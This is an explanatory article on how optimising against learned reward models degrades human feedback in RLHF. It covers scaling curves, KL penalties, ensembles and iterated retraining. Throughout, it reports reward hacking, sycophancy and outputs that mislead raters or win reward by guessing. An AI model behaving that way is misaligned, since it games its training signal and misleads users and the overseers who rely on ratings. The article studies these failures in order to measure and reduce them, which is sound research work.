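# How Optimisation Degrades Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

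## How human ratings become a training signal, and how that signal can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful reply or a fair summary, so RLHF learns the rule from people's judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Labs now use it alongside newer methods, such as training on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark.

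RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, but a highly rated output isn't necessarily good. Stronger optimisation for high ratings may make them a less reliable sign of quality. Feedback degradation is a decline during training in how much human feedback, or a model built from it, reveals about the quality of outputs.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The process usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Raters, the people a developer pays to judge outputs, see a prompt with two replies and choose the better one. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper,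 Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one kind of reply is always worth 1 to the rater. A second kind is worth 10 when the rater notices its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth 0 otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second has the higher average value.

In the next step a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, learns to predict the raters' choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

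P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores three points more, 95% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

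The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy π produces in reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. This score is the proxy reward: it stands in for the quality that developers care about. π₀ is the starting model. KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows fastest when the policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the starting model hardly ever produced. Developers choose β, a positive number. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score. Most RLHF systems still used a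 penalty of this kind in 2026, according to Lambert.

The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because it shows what happens to errors:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The score sits in an exponent. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores some output half a point too high. That output then gains a factor of e^5, about 148, over an output with the correct score.

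### True quality, the rating and the proxy reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves three quantities. True quality is how good an output is by the standard the developers care about, such as correctness. The human rating is how good a person judges the output to be. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of how a person would rate it.

A reply's true quality, its human rating and its proxy reward can differ. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One reply, confident and neatly laid out, recommends chlorine bleach, which destroys wool. A rater who has never washed wool may well prefer it to a plainer, correct reply, giving a high rating to bad advice. Another reply gives sound advice in eleven numbered steps, four of which repeat the others. A real rater would find it tiresome, but its proxy reward is near the top because numbered steps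 won many comparisons in the reward model's training data. A third reply reads "Cold water and wool detergent, never bleach." Its true quality is high because it would save the jumper, but its proxy reward is low because short replies seldom won in the training data.

Gaps like these do little harm while nobody selects for them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. The starting model produces a good output (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a middling one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If we fill in the numbers by assuming that only the bad output has this feature, at a strength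 of 1, the good, middling and bad outputs get rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

This reward appears fairly accurate on the starting model's outputs, where its correlation with true quality is 0.82. Under the solution above with β = 0.1, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because the policy mostly replaces middling outputs with good ones. At β = 0.02, the policy produces the bad output 86% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47. The average proxy reward still rises, from 0.45 for the starting model to 0.53 at β = 0.1 and 0.63 at β = 0.02.

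Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher quality, and experiments with real reward models show the same rise and fall in quality. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but without a matching gain in quality.

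### Four routes to degradation

Casper and colleagues compiled the fullest early list of problems that can arise in RLHF. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if addressing it would require a different method. Four of their entries describe how optimisation and human feedback can undermine each other. Two surveys from 2026 cover many of the same problems with more theory.

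**The policy reaches outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.** A reward model learns from the kind of output that raters saw. Optimisation moves the policy away from those outputs and towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that average error over the labelled comparisons matters less than error on the outputs that optimisation selects. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be a poor target. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL divergence. This failure can occur even when every rater has judged correctly. Many different reward models fit the same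 correct labels, which is partly why Casper and colleagues class the problem as fundamental.

**The policy's outputs skew the data for the next reward model.** Developers can update a stale reward model by collecting fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs, which Lambert reports they regard as the best kind of data. But the policy then determines what raters see. If the reward model slightly overrates bulleted lists, the policy produces more of them, and soon both replies in a typical comparison are lists, so raters have no chance to prefer a paragraph. Casper and colleagues describe this as "auto-induced distributional shift", in which features with inflated scores become too common in the data, features with deflated scores disappear from it, and the error becomes hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing alternatives. Raters still label the data honestly, but their comparisons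 no longer test the error. Casper and colleagues thought the problem tractable if developers refresh the ratings at suitable intervals, since refreshing too often wastes information in the old ratings and refreshing too seldom lets the policy drift. Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that the policy and evaluator often stabilise their shared blind spots over repeated rounds.

**Outputs that look good can mislead raters.** When this happens, the labels themselves are wrong. Raters can only report what they approve of, so an output that wins undeserved approval still earns reward. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for their scores. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. That experiment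 shows that raters are fallible, but not that optimisation exploits their fallibility. Similar caution applies to blaming optimisation for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for it. Models show some sycophancy before any RLHF, and in 2023 Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much RLHF added. By 2026 Wang and colleagues were listing it among the main forms of reward hacking. Casper and colleagues' 2023 list classes the underlying problem, that people can be fooled, as fundamental.

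**Raters get tired, and some comparisons are too close to judge.** Raters lose interest and concentration, and those paid per item have a reason to hurry. Some comparisons are hard even for a rested rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had first found one reply only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases, a result that chance could easily produce. In the other 46 cases, the rate was 74%. Optimisation probably makes close comparisons more common, because reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's outputs and two replies to the same prompt become more alike. Errors from tiredness are ordinary label noise and would occur without any optimisation.

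Whether such noise matters depends on whether it consistently favours some kinds of reply. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap between two replies by a number for each rater's reliability. When the standard formula gives a 73% chance of picking the better reply, a rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. These errors shrink the gaps that the reward model learns but don't change the order of the replies, and more ratings will help. But if tired raters tend to pick the longer reply, the reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, and the policy then writes longer replies.

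There is evidence of systematic bias in rating errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would flip some close verdicts, but removing raters whose errors were purely random would hardly shift the mean that far.

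Whether labels are unbiased or systematically biased is a separate question from whether a problem is tractable or fundamental, and it is more useful to a developer deciding what to do next. More ratings help when the labels are unbiased, provided that they cover the outputs where the reward model errs. If the labels are systematically biased, collecting more from the same people under the same conditions trains the reward model to reproduce the bias more precisely.

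### Measuring degradation

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to plot the proxy reward and true quality over the course of training and check whether they diverge. True quality is hard to measure, however. In simulated experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters, and its scores are defined as true quality. With real people, developers usually rely on new human judgments. Casper and colleagues object that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so an output that fools the raters raises both the proxy reward and the measured quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests to the human judgments for a final check.

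Researchers can also give raters questions with known answers and measure their errors, especially the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. If this rate is higher for the trained policy than for the starting model, on the same questions and with comparable raters, the labels have got worse. The rate does not show whether raters were misled or tired. It also does not measure flaws in the reward model, which a policy can exploit even when raters make no mistakes. Finally, this method needs an answer key, and developers use RLHF largely for qualities that have no answer key, such as tone and helpfulness.

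Agreement between raters needs no answer key, so it is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. Casper and colleagues found rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known early RLHF projects. Specialists do no better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for a model trained on the labels, but a model could exceed it. One that always sided with the majority of the three would match individual experts roughly 85% of the time.

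Low agreement between raters may mean only that the responses being compared were close in quality. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they mostly picked the same one.

High agreement among raters can be a worse sign than low agreement, because raters who all fall for the same confident error agree perfectly. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, and finds that the two groups differ widely on individual items. Checking each rater against their own earlier answers does not solve the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater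 who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant emotional support, will pass every consistency test.

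## Optimising against a fixed reward model

The clearest evidence that a reward model can fail on correct labels comes from experiments in which a program or a second model supplies the labels, and its judgements are correct by definition. These experiments have no human raters who could be misled or get tired, so any damage must come from the reward model and the optimisation against it.

### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

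In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. They trained a reward model on pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, to predict which clip a judge would prefer. In most runs the judge was a program that chose between clips using the game's real score. The reward model normally kept receiving new labels while the agent trained, up to 6,800 in all.

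Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the original agent, which had learned while the reward model was still being trained. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves for those three games (one run each) show the predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply, because the new agent had found behaviour to which the frozen model assigned too much reward. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, which is an early argument for retraining on fresh labels.

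### Gao and colleagues' scaling curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the failure seen in the Atari test grows in language models. Buying enough human judgments to fit a curve would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It scored both replies in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

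They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the model itself unchanged, and its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

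best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how much each step away from the starting model improves quality at first, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

For best-of-n, the slope of the score curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b), where the score peaks at a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

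With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 replies per prompt. The whole gain is lost at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million replies per prompt, so best-of-n users will rarely see more than the start of the decline. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

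Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. KL divergence also doesn't allow a fair comparison between the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence for the same gain. The methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

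Larger reward models helped in a regular way. For reinforcement learning, a stayed the same at every size and only b fell. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a small fall in b has a large effect. With a = 1, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though this last result rests on only two policy sizes.

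These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts vary more. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would disagree with that ranking, but the gold score is true quality by definition in this setup. The labels therefore match true quality, but the curves cannot capture any gap between labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

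Some evidence also comes from human labels. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This check can't detect errors that both models learned from the same dataset, so the first model's scores may have begun to diverge from human preferences earlier.

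### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the falling half of the curve. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that an extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

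If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of quality, so quality still rises. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse in the region the policy is moving towards. Gao and colleagues give the example that longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Limited data doesn't make the fall inevitable either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses an ideal reward model that scores each output at its expected quality given the labels. If the labels provide no information about an output, it gets the average score. Optimising against such a model can stop improving expected quality, but can't reduce it. Real reward models cause trouble because they give confident high scores to outputs unlike any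 in their training data.

The three-output example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows the whole process in miniature. The version worked earlier gave the irrelevant feature to the bad output alone. The paper gives some of it to all three, so the proxy rewards are 0.62 for the good output (true quality 0.9), 0.48 for the middling one (0.6) and 0.64 for the bad one (0.4). The bad output now beats the good one by only 0.02. Putting these scores into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives:

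| Penalty strength β | Good | Middling | Bad | Average quality | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.552 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.594 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.617 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.625 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.634 |

By β = 0.04 the policy has replaced nearly all the middling outputs, mostly with good ones. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by swapping good outputs for bad ones, so further optimisation does this. The bad output becomes more likely than the good one at a β of about 0.006. The proxy reward had the same small error from the beginning, but the error did little harm while the policy could still make larger, genuine gains.

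### The KL penalty and early stopping

In the table, average quality is highest when β is 0.04. But a developer who can't see the average quality column has no way to pick that row, because the proxy reward rises all the way down the table.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested the effect of adding one. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, as stopping training early would have done. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. By contrast, Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance but requires more training steps, though he gives no data for this. Based on the published measurements, I would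 treat the penalty as a form of early stopping, which still requires fresh human judgments to decide when to stop.

A small experiment shows how a KL penalty can look more effective than it is. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained models of roughly GPT-2's size (tiny by current standards) and compared replies to the same prompts at successive points in training. Abahana counted a case of reward hacking whenever the proxy reward rose while an AI judge's score fell. The rate was 14.5% without a KL penalty and 0.8% with β = 0.005. But the policy had barely changed in the second condition, where 99 of the 128 comparisons showed no change in either score. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.03), the rate was 9.4%.

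A KL penalty also cannot make up for what the reward leaves out. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length, without human labels, and kept a KL penalty of 0.02 throughout. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions still fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model filled its word limit before reaching the line for its answer.

There is also a theoretical argument that the penalty can fail completely. It concerns heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Consider a policy that behaves exactly like the starting model, except that with a small probability ε it picks one of the starting model's outputs whose reward error exceeds some large number t. If a share p of the starting model's outputs have errors that large, then

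- the KL divergence is at most ε · ln(1/p), and
- the average proxy reward rises by roughly ε · t or more.

With normally distributed errors, ln(1/p) grows like t². More extreme errors therefore require more KL divergence per point of reward, so the penalty discourages the policy from seeking them. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, with p = 1/t², ln(1/p) is only 2·ln t. If t is one million and ε is one in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 while the KL divergence stays below 0.03. If the errors are also independent of quality, average quality doesn't change. No value of β prevents this, because a large enough t always makes the gain in reward exceed the KL penalty. In the exact solution, the constant Z becomes infinite.

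I don't think this is what usually happens. Replies have a maximum length, so their scores have a maximum too. Reinforcement learning can also only reinforce outputs that the policy samples, and the errors in this example occur once in a trillion outputs. But the argument does show that a small KL divergence does not prove safety.

### Changing the score instead

Other defences keep the same human labels but alter the score that the policy receives.

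An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Suppose three of them give a good output 0.62, 0.60 and 0.63, and a bad one 0.64, 0.50 and 0.45. Only the first model scores the bad output higher. If the policy receives the lowest of the three scores, the good output gets 0.60 and the bad one 0.45. This works because the models' scores for the bad output differ. If all three have learned from the labels to score numbered lists highly, they will all overrate a pointless numbered list, and taking the lowest score won't help much. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

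Abahana tested a method related to the ensemble that needs less compute. It scores each reply four times with random parts of a single reward model switched off, and subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. Cases of reward hacking fell from 37 of 256 to 29 with a light penalty and 28 with a heavier one, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. Many of the original 37 cases may also be noise rather than exploitation. Without the penalty, the proxy rose and the judge fell in 37 cases, the reverse happened in 30, both rose in 26, and both fell in 27, which is not far from what two unrelated scores would produce.

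Weight averaging also starts from several reward models, but averages their parameters to make a single model. Running this model takes no more compute than running one of the originals, and quirks that only one of the originals had tend to shrink. Errors common to all of them remain, as they do in an ensemble. Averaging also removes the disagreement between the models, which can serve as a warning in an ensemble.

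Constrained optimisation aims for a target reward instead of the highest possible reward. Lambert lists it among the remedies for overoptimisation. In one version, the developer looks for the policy that reaches a chosen average proxy reward while moving as little as possible from the starting model. In the three-output example, a target of 0.617 gives an average quality of 0.86, the best in the table, while a target of 0.634 gives 0.55, the worst. So the method works if the developer knows the proxy reward at which quality peaks, but here setting the target 0.017 too high is enough to cause this drop.

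Reward shaping transforms the score before it is used to train the policy, usually so that very high scores earn little or no extra reward. Capping the scores in the example at 0.62 makes the good and bad outputs tie. Even with β close to zero, the policy keeps them in their original proportions of 49 to 2, and average quality reaches 0.88, higher than in any row of the table. A cap also removes the heavy tail from the argument above. However, the policy can't learn to prefer one output over another if both score at or above the cap. A cap of 0.64 or higher has no effect here, and at 0.48 or lower all three outputs get the same score and the policy learns nothing.

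Choosing the cap, the target or the stopping point is the same problem in each case, and we can't solve it using the proxy reward. With an ensemble, disagreement between the models gives some information about where the errors are. That seems to me the better reason to use ensembles, even though the gains are partial.

### Accuracy is a weak guide to the resulting policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the reply labelled as better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from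 optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model.

The rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful but imprecise predictor, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. The correlation may be even weaker in practice, where reward models differ in more ways than the share of flipped labels.

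The three-output example shows why. Its reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting model, because nearly every pair contains the good output and the middling one. Yet under strong optimisation it drives the policy to the bad output, which has a quality of 0.4. A reward model that swapped the good and middling outputs but correctly put the bad one last would rank only 8% of pairs correctly, but it would drive the policy to the middling output, which has a quality of 0.6. The result of strong optimisation depends on which output the reward model ranks first, and few of the pairs test that.

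Wen and colleagues found something similar. For PPO, the reward model's accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred reply in each test pair came from near the top of the gold ranking. For best-of-n, which optimises less hard, replies from the middle of the ranking were more informative. Test sets with more replies per prompt also gave better predictions, even with the same annotation budget.

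### Where the pattern holds in newer training

Four years after Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues repeated the simulation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted a formula for how the gold score depends on the amount of data, which the earlier study had lacked. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, growth is this slow because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution improves only slowly as M grows. In the simplest case of the theory, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling on quality by about 37%.

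The trend is slow, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root (it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), although tests on larger proxies favoured the square root. The trend persisted when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a tighter limit leaves information in the labels unused and a looser one risks overoptimisation. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

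Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, one of the best-known biases, did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

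The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on a different, harder medical test until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy score had risen to 72%, but the gold score had fallen a few points from its peak. On science questions, the drop was 22 points. The paper's remedy is to leave out part of the rubric during training, so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit.

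In image generators too, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that proxy scores rose quickly while gold scores fell sharply. Its method reduces the damage by regulating how far each training update can go, and it achieved higher gold scores than the standard methods at similar proxy scores. On one of the three tasks, however, the standard methods' gold scores hardly dropped although the images had visibly deteriorated, which shows that the gold score, also automatic, can miss the same damage as the proxy.

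*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that, like best-of-n, select among outputs without further training. Depending on the conditions, quality under these methods can rise and then fall, but it can also improve throughout, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore can't assume that a dip early in a run means quality has passed its peak, or that a rise will be followed by a fall.

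Training on problems that a program can mark removes the need for a learned reward model and so avoids the errors described here. But Wang and colleagues note that a program which checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. The policy can therefore learn to guess even when every answer is marked correctly.

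## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

Developers can fix a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs by collecting human ratings of the newest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model on those ratings and optimising the policy again. This cycle is known as iterated RLHF. If the raters judge accurately, each round should repair the errors exposed by the previous round of optimisation.

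Two studies disagree about whether retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs works. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe how the policy's outputs can reinforce the reward model's errors even when every label is correct.

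### Why developers rate the newest outputs

The practice is older than ChatGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. Fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks, such as writing in a given style.

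In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few outputs that good. Training a policy to score highly pushes its outputs into this range. They therefore had crowdworkers compare outputs from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process.

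"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also reports a controlled test of two policies. The reward model for the first was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' outputs. The reward model for the second was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between outputs from early models, best-of-n selections and newer RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the amount of data and the settings were the same, the improvement must have come from the choice of outputs to compare. This remains some of the best evidence for iterated RLHF because the raters were real people.

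Crowdworkers liked the trained policies less than the reward model predicted. RLHF also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which narrows the data for the next round. To keep some variety, Bai and colleagues deployed several versions of the policy at once.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared training schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to simulate the rater. In the periodic schedule, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their original starting points after every 25,600 choices, using all the data so far. This worked better than collecting the same number of choices up front. Shorter periods help more, but each one requires retraining both models.

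Updating both models a little after every 64 choices avoids that drawback, but earlier algorithms of this kind improve for a while and then collapse, even with a steady supply of fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. If the reward model gives one reply a 70% chance of beating another, the ordinary signals are +0.2 for the better reply and −0.2 for the worse one. Adding a constant of 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. Because this fix does not change how the reward model is trained, the collapse may have had more to do with the policy update than with bad scores.

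Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much repetition should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, and each new reward model has the same constants a and b. Then

gold score = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the formula gives a score of 1.2 after one round, 2.6 after two and 4.0 after four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.4, so each extra round adds less if the total distance is fixed. But if every round runs to its own peak, the formula predicts that k rounds will gain k times as much as one, with no limit. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail at some point and did not test its assumptions.

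### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the missing experiment, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the rater. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers trained a new proxy on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds per method, and tested each policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

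They compared options for three decisions:

- **Which data to keep.** The proxy could learn from the latest round only, from all rounds together, or from a sample of all rounds no larger than a single round.
- **How to combine reward models.** The policy could train against the newest proxy, an ensemble of all the proxies so far, or one model with their averaged weights.
- **Where to restart the policy.** Each round could begin from the original supervised model, from the last policy, or from a point between the last policy and its own starting point.

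When the researchers kept all the data and restarted the policy from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round. Gold scores also rose, but by less each time, and for most methods the gains had largely levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every method. Average scores did not capture all of it, because the mismatch between the full distributions of proxy and gold scores still grew at high KL divergence in every round, though fastest in the first.

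The difference was largest far from the starting model. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive with every method of handling the data, as long as the policy restarted from the supervised model.

Training the reward model on data from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of this advantage probably came from having more labels. By the fourth round, this method had four times as many as the others, and more labels reduce overoptimisation even in a single round. A sample from all rounds, limited to the size of one round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The extra labels can't explain all of the improvement over the first round, however, because the method that used only the latest data also improved substantially with just one round's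 worth of labels.

Combining reward models into an ensemble made little difference when the proxies were small, but with larger proxies it came close to the results of keeping all the data.

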